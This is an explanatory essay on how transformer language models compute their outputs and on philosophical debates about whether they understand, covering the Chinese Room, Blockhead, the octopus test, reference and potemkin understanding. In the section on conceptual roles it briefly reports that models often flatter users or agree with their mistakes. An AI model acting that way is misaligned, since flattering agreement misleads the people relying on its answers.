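# Whether language models understand, judge or learn from context at inference time

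## What does a language model do when it answers a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some writing, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

People disagree sharply about what this procedure amounts to. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some researchers credit the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others attribute the same performance to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Much of the argument depends on details of how the models work.

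### From prompt to next word

An English speaker would continue the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the verb agrees with the subject, "keys", and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to Krishnamurthy's *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The prompt here has five tokens if each word is one token. Each token has an embedding, which is its own column of numbers in a large table. In Meta's Llama 3, an embedding is 4,096 numbers long. At this stage, the numbers for "cabinet" are the same in every sentence, apart from some added information about its position.

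The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in full in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer has from 12 to 96 or more layers. Each token position has a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers twice, once through attention and once through a feed-forward network.

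Attention moves information from one position to another. From the running list at each position, the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

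The dot in $q_i \cdot k_j$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, only keeps the results from growing too large.

Invented figures show the effect. The model has processed the text up to "cabinet" and has to predict a verb. Suppose the comparison gives scores of 2 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" and 0 for "to", ignoring both instances of "the". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let the value be +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else. The weighted sum is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420, which is on the plural side. If "cabinet" had scored 2 and "keys" 1, the sum would have been −0.420, and this part of the model would have pushed the prediction towards "is".

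A real layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads (eight per layer in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately, so only attention lets one position affect another. The network multiplies the running list by a learned matrix, applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the simple function sets negative numbers to zero.

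After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities by the same exponential recipe:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(z_w/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the "temperature", a setting that the user or the developer chooses. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2.0 for "are", 1.0 for "is" and 0.1 for "were" (the scores come from a worked example by Krishnamurthy). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probability of "are" rises to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to 0.50 at a temperature of 2. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the sequence. The model then runs again on "The keys to the cabinet are", and the process repeats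 until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The user's prompt is just the first part of the sequence and gets no special treatment.

A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table and learned matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers in the running lists, queries, keys, values and scores that it computes from the weights and a particular text.

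### What training changes

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures. At each position, an optimisation algorithm, which can change any of the weights, adjusts them slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

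Post-training changes the weights again. Developers train the base model on examples of prompts with good responses. They then reinforce responses that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a program's tests. Some methods update the whole model, while others freeze most of it and train a small set of weights.

Then comes inference, the period in which people use the finished model. The weights do not change at all, however long the conversation.

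Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the pretraining stage that a language model only ever predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or understand. This reasoning leaves out post-training, which optimises for other things than the next token of a web page. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system came to do. Rejecting the fallacy does not show that models do reason or understand. A model might predict the next token by tracking the grammar of the sentence or by using a simple shortcut, and the training objective alone does not settle which.

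### What lasts for a token, a conversation or longer

| What | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The query, the scores and the probabilities at one position | One token |
| The text in the context, with the keys and values computed from it | One conversation, up to the limit of the context window |
| Notes or files that other software saves and puts back into the context | Across conversations |
| The weights | Until the developer trains the model again |

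The context is all the text the model can use to produce its next token: instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. Its maximum length is the context window. Krishnamurthy puts a typical window at around 100,000 tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin mention special designs that reach into the millions. Software usually caches the keys and values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache adds no information, since the model could recompute it from the text.

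A language model on its own carries nothing over from one user's conversation to the next. Products that seem to remember their users rely on external memory, which other software manages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of a task.

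### Written reasoning as extra computation

A single pass through the model's layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, because each layer uses the output of the one before and the number of layers is fixed. This limit hardly affects a sum such as 17 + 25, but it matters for problems with many steps that each depend on the previous result, such as tracking a ball through a long series of swaps among five cups.

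A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps. When it writes "30 + 12" on the way to 42, those tokens join the context, and attention at later positions can draw on them. Generating each new token also takes another full pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that without written steps, the network's depth limits the number of serial computations, and that with $T$ intermediate tokens the number can rise to $T$.

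How much intermediate steps help depends on how many the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates a state, as the cup problem requires. Transformers that answer at once cannot do this for inputs of every length, unless two classes of problems that theorists generally believe are different turn out to be the same. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and therefore any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

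These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't show that training finds such a setting, or that a given model's written reasoning is sound. They do refute the argument that a network of fixed depth can never carry out a long computation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) studies another way to add steps, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly without producing any text.

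### Looking inside

A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" has the right answer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Researchers have two main ways of checking what happened inside the model.

One method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. For grammatical number, they collect activations from many sentences, label each as singular or plural, and fit the classifier. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about number, but not that the model uses it to choose the verb. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

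To find out whether a model uses the information a probe recovers, researchers have to change the model's activations and see what happens, which is called a causal intervention. Millière and Buckner give the example of *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), which studied BERT, a language model from 2018. Lasri and colleagues first trained probes that recovered almost all the information about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. When they then erased the directions the probes had found, BERT got worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using that information. But erasing from the noun the directions that encode number in verbs did little harm, so it matters which encoding a probe has found.

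A probe can rely on information in a model's activations that has little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma 2 and broke it down into features, meaning directions in the activations that correspond to some property. Disabling the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

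In later work on subject–verb agreement, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) found a single direction in each of six models that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Flipping it on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When the same kind of intervention was applied throughout generation, GPT-2 wrote "all men is created equal".

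Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the grammatical number of "keys" through Pythia-1b, a small open model. Ten units in the feed-forward layers register the plural at the subject, one attention head carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight more units there adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Replacing the circuit's activations with their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in activations from the matching sentence with "key" moved the prediction 83% of the way to the other verb form. The circuit is not the whole mechanism, and the team pruned it partly by hand, but it closely resembles the toy calculation above, in which a number feature travels from the subject to the verb.

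Interventions can also mislead, because a change to the activations may produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for this by adding pathways to a model and checking whether an apparently successful intervention still works when those pathways are switched off.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further facts can overturn. A model may succeed without the capacity because the test questions were in its training data, or because it relies on a shallow pattern, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. It may also have the capacity and fail for reasons that have little to do with it.

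Subject-verb agreement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a language model applies a general rule or relies on surface heuristics. Models do worse when a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that this may mean they rely on heuristics. The same paper observes that people find such sentences hard too, and few would conclude that people lack the rule. Pythia-1b ended its training with 94.8% accuracy, and its mistakes were on sentences with a distracting noun, yet Yao and colleagues identified a circuit that carries the subject's number past the distraction. Millière and Buckner also report that models trained only on text with subject and verb side by side still got agreement right when many words separated the two, which a shallow heuristic does not easily explain.

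Test scores can also fail to show changes in how a model produces its answers. Pythia-1b was already at 99.0% accuracy after less than 2% of its training. Over the rest of training, its accuracy fell by about four points, while a different attention head took over carrying grammatical number from the two that had done so earlier.

Agreement is a small, well-defined skill, and researchers needed years of work on modest models to get this far with it. The disputes about language models concern much larger claims: that a model understands the text it processes, that it exercises judgement when it gives a verdict on a case no explicit rule settles, and that it has learned something when it does a task better after a few examples or applies a rule from a document it has just been given.

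Learning usually means a lasting change in the learner. Training changes a model's weights in this way, but inference leaves them exactly as they were. Yet a prompt that pairs a few numbers with their squares can be enough for a model to square the next one. This effect is called in-context learning, and van Duijn and colleagues write of a growing role for learning at inference time. The examples can change only the context and the activations computed from it. Either this temporary change is enough for learning, or the model could already square numbers and the examples only indicated which task to do.

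## What would it mean for a language model to understand?

Two people can agree on everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it understands, because they use the word differently. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues set out the main uses in philosophy, psychology and AI research, without arguing for one over the others. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who claims that a machine understands has to say which system understands, what it understands, and what the relation consists in.

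### Two programs that predict a fall

Their main example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION instead calculates the distance as $d = \frac{1}{2} g t^2$, where $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which slowed the objects measured for the table.

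One scientist might conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scored higher, while another might say that EQUATION does because of how it works. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether understanding consists of performing well or whether performance is only evidence of it.

Model-based accounts locate understanding inside the system, in its representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On these accounts, EQUATION has a better claim to understanding than LOOK-UP, whatever their scores. Its formula captures how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the fall), whereas LOOK-UP has only separate entries from which somebody else could work this out. A formula that is strictly false of objects falling through air may still support understanding, since physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes and other fictions, and philosophers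 disagree about whether understanding requires true representations. A more serious problem for these accounts is that an internal representation may have no effect on what the system does. Most people would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if their brain encoded it.

Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. If the ability is passing this particular test, LOOK-UP understands more. But researchers usually want a score to measure a broader ability, so they add cases that are new to the system. Suppose LOOK-UP's table contains all the times in the original test, and an examiner replaces one question in ten with a time that is not in the table. LOOK-UP cannot answer the new questions, so its score drops to about 75%. EQUATION stays at 76% if it is as accurate on the new times as on the old ones. If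 half the questions are new, LOOK-UP scores 41.5% and EQUATION still scores 76%.

So an ability-based account can favour either program, depending on which ability matters. Also, no finite set of tests settles which ability a system has. For example, if EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum, and a researcher might have to look at the formula to find out.

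Some philosophers also require a causal history in which the representation or ability came from the right kind of contact with its target. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, which it never had, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If it seems natural to say that the system understands only the Alex it met, the reason must be its history, because nothing in its workings or behaviour distinguishes the two. LOOK-UP meets this requirement if its entries are real measurements, although its contact is with particular falls and not with gravity in general. The origin of EQUATION's formula is unspecified, so we cannot yet rank the two programs by causal history.

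Another possible requirement is experience, which does not rank the two programs. This requirement is most plausible for understanding other people. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says we assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin, and that ChatGPT is not embedded in the world in this way. But experience might matter only as a way to acquire a good internal model. Even if someone must have loved to have a good model of love, the understanding could still consist in the model.

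### Which system, and what does it understand?

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of system. A base system is a general technique, such as transformer language models as a class. A trained system is one model with its weights fixed. An embedded system is a trained model with resources it draws on while running, such as web search or a person's instructions. A distributed system is the model and those resources as a unit. Understanding may then belong to the whole but to none of its parts, as a scientific community might understand something that no single member does.

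Evidence about one level often doesn't apply to another. For example, the limit on sequential steps in a single pass doesn't apply to a model that can write its steps down. A failure by one model from 2019 is not evidence about every transformer. Some commercial chatbots pass each query to one of several models, which makes the levels harder to distinguish.

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a law graduate does that, examiners infer legal understanding, because people who score high usually have relevant knowledge and experience. GPT-4 had never practised law, and its score may not have reflected the general ability that the exam measures in humans.

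### The Chinese Room

Some arguments try to settle whether machines understand without examining any trained model. The best known, in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), dates from a time when AI programs followed rules people wrote by hand. Searle's example was Roger Schank's programs for answering questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger.

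Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he sends out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Because he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can never be enough by itself for understanding.

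The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the wider target of Searle's argument as functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. If he is right, neither good performance nor any internal structure that a program can specify is enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also rejects the suggestion that some subsystem of his mind would understand it, because the subsystem would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the part of him that understands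 English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

That complaint is fair, but a similar one applies to Searle. He infers from his own failure to understand that nothing inside him understands. The inference works only if he would be aware of any understanding in a part of himself. A defender of the systems reply will deny that he would, and the thought experiment gives neither side a way to check.

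The robot reply puts the program in charge of a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes his main claim, because it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Searle thinks that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have, and that whether other materials could have them is an empirical question, so he does not rule out that a machine could understand.

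Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room gets much of its persuasive force from the picture of a person leafing through a rulebook. In that picture, somebody wrote the rules in advance, and the symbols are related only as the rules state. Nobody wrote the rules in a trained network, which has learned systematic relations between its representations of different words. Kim does not take this as proof of understanding, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

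But Searle meant his argument to cover every formal program, and a person with enough time could do a transformer's multiplications by hand. A deployed model is also like a fixed rulebook in one respect, because its weights don't change while people use it. Kim's point makes the intuition less trustworthy but doesn't change the logic of the argument, which Kim largely accepts.

### Blockhead

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sense. A machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It could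 pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it says.

An examiner can expose LOOK-UP by asking about a time missing from its table. Blockhead works the same way, but this test fails because its table covers every conversation an examiner could try. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, which favours some form of model-based account. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this and argues that the machine's deficiency lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

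One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

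A language model with a trillion weights stores everything it has learned in $10^{12}$ numbers, so it cannot contain Blockhead's table of $10^{1500}$ conversations. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that was not in the training data. So although Blockhead shows that sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence, it does not show that language models lack it. Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own.

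A better comparison for sceptics is a version of LOOK-UP that fills the gaps in its table by averaging the entries on either side. In a vacuum, an object falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two, so with entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP would answer 12.25 metres for one and a half seconds, where the formula gives 11.0. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the error would never be much more than a centimetre, and tests within the range of the table would hardly distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. LOOK-UP would still have no answer for times beyond the end of the table. This method is called interpolation, and the more sophisticated sceptics whom Millière and Buckner describe think that language models do little else. They point out that a model's performance can drop sharply when someone rewords a task or changes its structure slightly. A thought experiment can't establish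 whether they are right, because that depends on what trained models do.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains the communicative intents that people can use them to convey. To understand an expression $e$ is to recover the intent $i$ that goes with it. A system trained only to predict text receives a vast number of expressions but no intents, so in their view it has no way to learn the pairing.

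They illustrate this with two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies from statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow similar messages. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "sticks" with anything in the world.

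So Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have improved greatly since then, and Millière and Buckner report that they now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction but does not refute it, because a short conversation may not be a sensitive enough test.

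Today's chatbots also learn from more than form. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allow that a system might learn some meaning from photographs or from dialogues marked with signs of success or failure. Post-training on human ratings supplies roughly this kind of signal, so their strict argument applies to base models trained on text, and much less clearly to chatbots.

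Even for base models, form is hard to separate from everything else. Bender and Koller claim that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, could not learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller reply that developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret such tests. But a model predicts the text of a unit test better if it works out the correct output, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is.

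They also consider whether a large enough quantity of text might suffice. They answer that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. An octopus that worked like Blockhead would have to do this, but a network too small to be Blockhead must be doing something else, which the argument leaves unspecified.

### Reference through the history of words

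In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that text is more than form because words have histories. According to externalism, a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, what a word refers to depends largely on the word's history.

Their example is Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only real belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be talking about anyone. Luke is talking about Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model that learned the name from the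 same sentence may be in Luke's position, because reference evidently does not require experience of Peano or true beliefs about him.

Kripke also required, however, that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that any intention required must be slight and implicit, since children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether models have even that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) criticised them for giving speakers' intentions too small a part in fixing reference. Other philosophers try to do without the intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a proposal by Koch in which models inherit reference from their training data, at least for proper names and some other terms. Koch argues that the models' design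 plays the role that intention plays in people, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use.

Inheriting reference from earlier uses of a word cannot explain every case. Models seem able to name new things, such as part of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters, and no chain of earlier uses leads back to those things.

Another difficulty with using externalism to defend machine understanding is that a speaker can refer to something while understanding almost nothing about it, as Luke does with Peano. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentence about Peano can be false rather than meaningless, but the model might understand it no better than Luke does, or not at all. They set aside even the question of whether the model itself refers, as opposed to its words. They also note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, whether a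 model could learn the relation between words and the world. A model's words might have that relation without the model having learned it.

Examining a model's activations would not settle what its words refer to, either. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which also applies Kripke's theory to AI, argues that reference does not depend on how a symbol fits into a network's calculations.

### Conceptual roles and functions

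In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models could capture meaning without reference. As Millière and Buckner present the argument, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, because the idea is connected to energy, friction and impossibility. People use concepts in these ways when they produce text, so text is rich evidence of the connections, and a model could learn them without any contact with the world.

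This account suits what language models are good at, but it has the same problems as the theory of meaning behind it. If a concept's meaning depends on its place in the whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from relations among words. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates this second problem. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about "water", but they were referring to different liquids.

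Millière and Buckner also raise the possibility that the correlations a model learns only imitate inferential roles. One could test this by checking whether a model that accepts a premise also accepts what follows from it in unfamiliar cases. In Block's version of the theory, the roles also include links to perception and action, which a text-only model does not have in any straightforward sense.

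Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can supply the missing connection with the world. They start from a common view that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and carrying it is the state's function. Because the state has a function, it can be wrong. For example, if a state in a frog's brain has the function of detecting flies, it misrepresents when a bee sets it off. Both evolution and learning can give a state such a function.

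Next-token prediction does not obviously select for internal states that are about the world rather than about text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises this as a problem for externalists too, since a causal link to the world inherited from human writing may not be enough to make a state about the world unless the state also has a function that involves the world. Mollo and Millière answer that post-training could supply such functions. When developers train a model towards responses that people prefer, and people prefer accurate ones, the training retains internal states partly because they help the model get facts right. Those states could then have the function of representing those facts, even in a model with no camera or body.

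The weak point is the step from what human raters prefer to what is accurate, because raters can reward only what looks right to them. Chen and colleagues warn that models often flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Training may therefore have selected some states for tracking facts and others for tracking what people like to hear. To apply Mollo and Millière's theory to a particular model, researchers would need to know what each state did and why training kept it. The theory also implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things if they had different histories. Many people who hold model-based accounts would reject that implication.

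### What a training objective does not settle

The training objective alone cannot settle these debates, because networks can meet the same objective in different ways. Suppose that a developer trains a network to predict measured falls and rewards only accuracy. The network could store the measurements or compute something close to the formula. On a model-based account, it understands how things fall only if it computes the formula. People commit the redescription fallacy when they infer that language models do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that developers train them to predict the next token.

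Kim cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. Partway through training, the network developed a systematic method of calculation that nobody had designed and that was not in its training data.

Predicting text well does not prove that a model understands it, because that inference also assumes there is only one way to do well. Millière and Buckner mention that an ability that seems to have come from nowhere can often be traced to the training data. For example, plausible chess moves are less impressive from a model trained on thousands of chess games.

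### What evidence would count

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded its internal representations, a second has its test scores, a third has studied its training and its interactions with people, and the fourth wants to know whether it ever feels anxious. Unless they say what they mean by "understanding", they will be arguing about different things.

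The kinds of evidence can also conflict. For example, training a model on text that another model wrote may raise its scores while weakening its connection with the world. People can combine the accounts, such as by requiring both a good internal representation and the ability to use it. Causal history and experience are additions to a model-based or ability-based account, and nobody has yet developed causal history into a standalone general account of understanding.

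| Account or requirement | Evidence that would count | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Features or circuits that match the structure of the target, and causal interventions showing that the model uses them | The match may cover only part of the target, and a probe can find information that the model never uses |
| Ability-based | Correct answers to new, reworded and "what if" questions about the target | The training data may contain similar questions, or a shallow pattern may give the right answers |
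| Causal history | Records of the training data, human feedback and other contact that link the model to the target | Philosophers disagree about which links are enough |
| Experience | A well-supported theory of which systems have experiences, applied to the model | No accepted theory or measure of experience exists |

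## What do tests of behaviour show about understanding?

A test of behaviour can distinguish understanding from a shallow pattern only when the two give different answers. In a vacuum, for example, an examiner can tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION only by asking about times that are missing from LOOK-UP's table.

### Questions that a shallow pattern gets wrong

Suppose a model gives the right price for seven pens at 3 dollars each. It may have multiplied, or its training data may have contained the problem and its answer. If an examiner changes the numbers to 13 pens at 17 dollars each, the stored answer will be wrong. If the question also mentions that the shop opened in 1987, a model that multiplies whatever numbers appear will get it wrong. The examiner could also say that every customer gets one of the seven pens free, and check whether the model takes 3 dollars off.

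Some philosophers treat the ability to answer "what if" questions as central to understanding. Chen and colleagues cite James Woodward's view that seeing how the parts of a system are connected means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands the system can tell which changes to one part would affect the others and which would make no difference.

It is hard to test a model on unseen questions, because developers train models on much of the web, and test questions end up there too. Researchers call this contamination, and one way to look for it is to compare two editions of the same exam. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models from Anthropic and DeepSeek did worse on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better in 2025. The models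 may have seen the 2024 problems in training, but the lower scores alone don't prove it.

A new question can also be too easy to test understanding. In the Harvard Gazette, the researcher Keyon Vafa imagines asking a language model what order to stack things in to balance a marble on a beach ball on a stove pot on grass. Vafa says that a model would get this right without having seen the question, which suggests that it has a working model of the physics. But the question already lists the objects from top to bottom, so a model could answer correctly by reversing the list.

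### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept but may not show that a model does. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant piece of text as right or wrong, and write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few systematic ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions $S$, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out every mistaken interpretation that people hold, so if a person's $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on $S$, it agrees everywhere.

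Correct answers on a test don't establish that a model understands a concept if the model can be wrong in ways no person is. Such a model could agree with the correct interpretation $f^*$ on every question in the test set $S$ and still differ from it elsewhere. The team calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme.

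Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so that the models wouldn't have seen them in training. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed to produce an example that met given constraints 40% of the time, and failed to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept 40% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a failure rate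 of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with a 23% failure rate, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did no better than DeepSeek-V3 at producing examples and did worse at editing them.

Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it, but some students can recite a definition and do little else with it. They partly answer this objection by counting only cases where a model both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. In those cases, the models' answers to further questions were only modestly better. They respond to the worry that the tasks were simply hard by giving examples of failures that nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than scores from people taking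 the same test would be.

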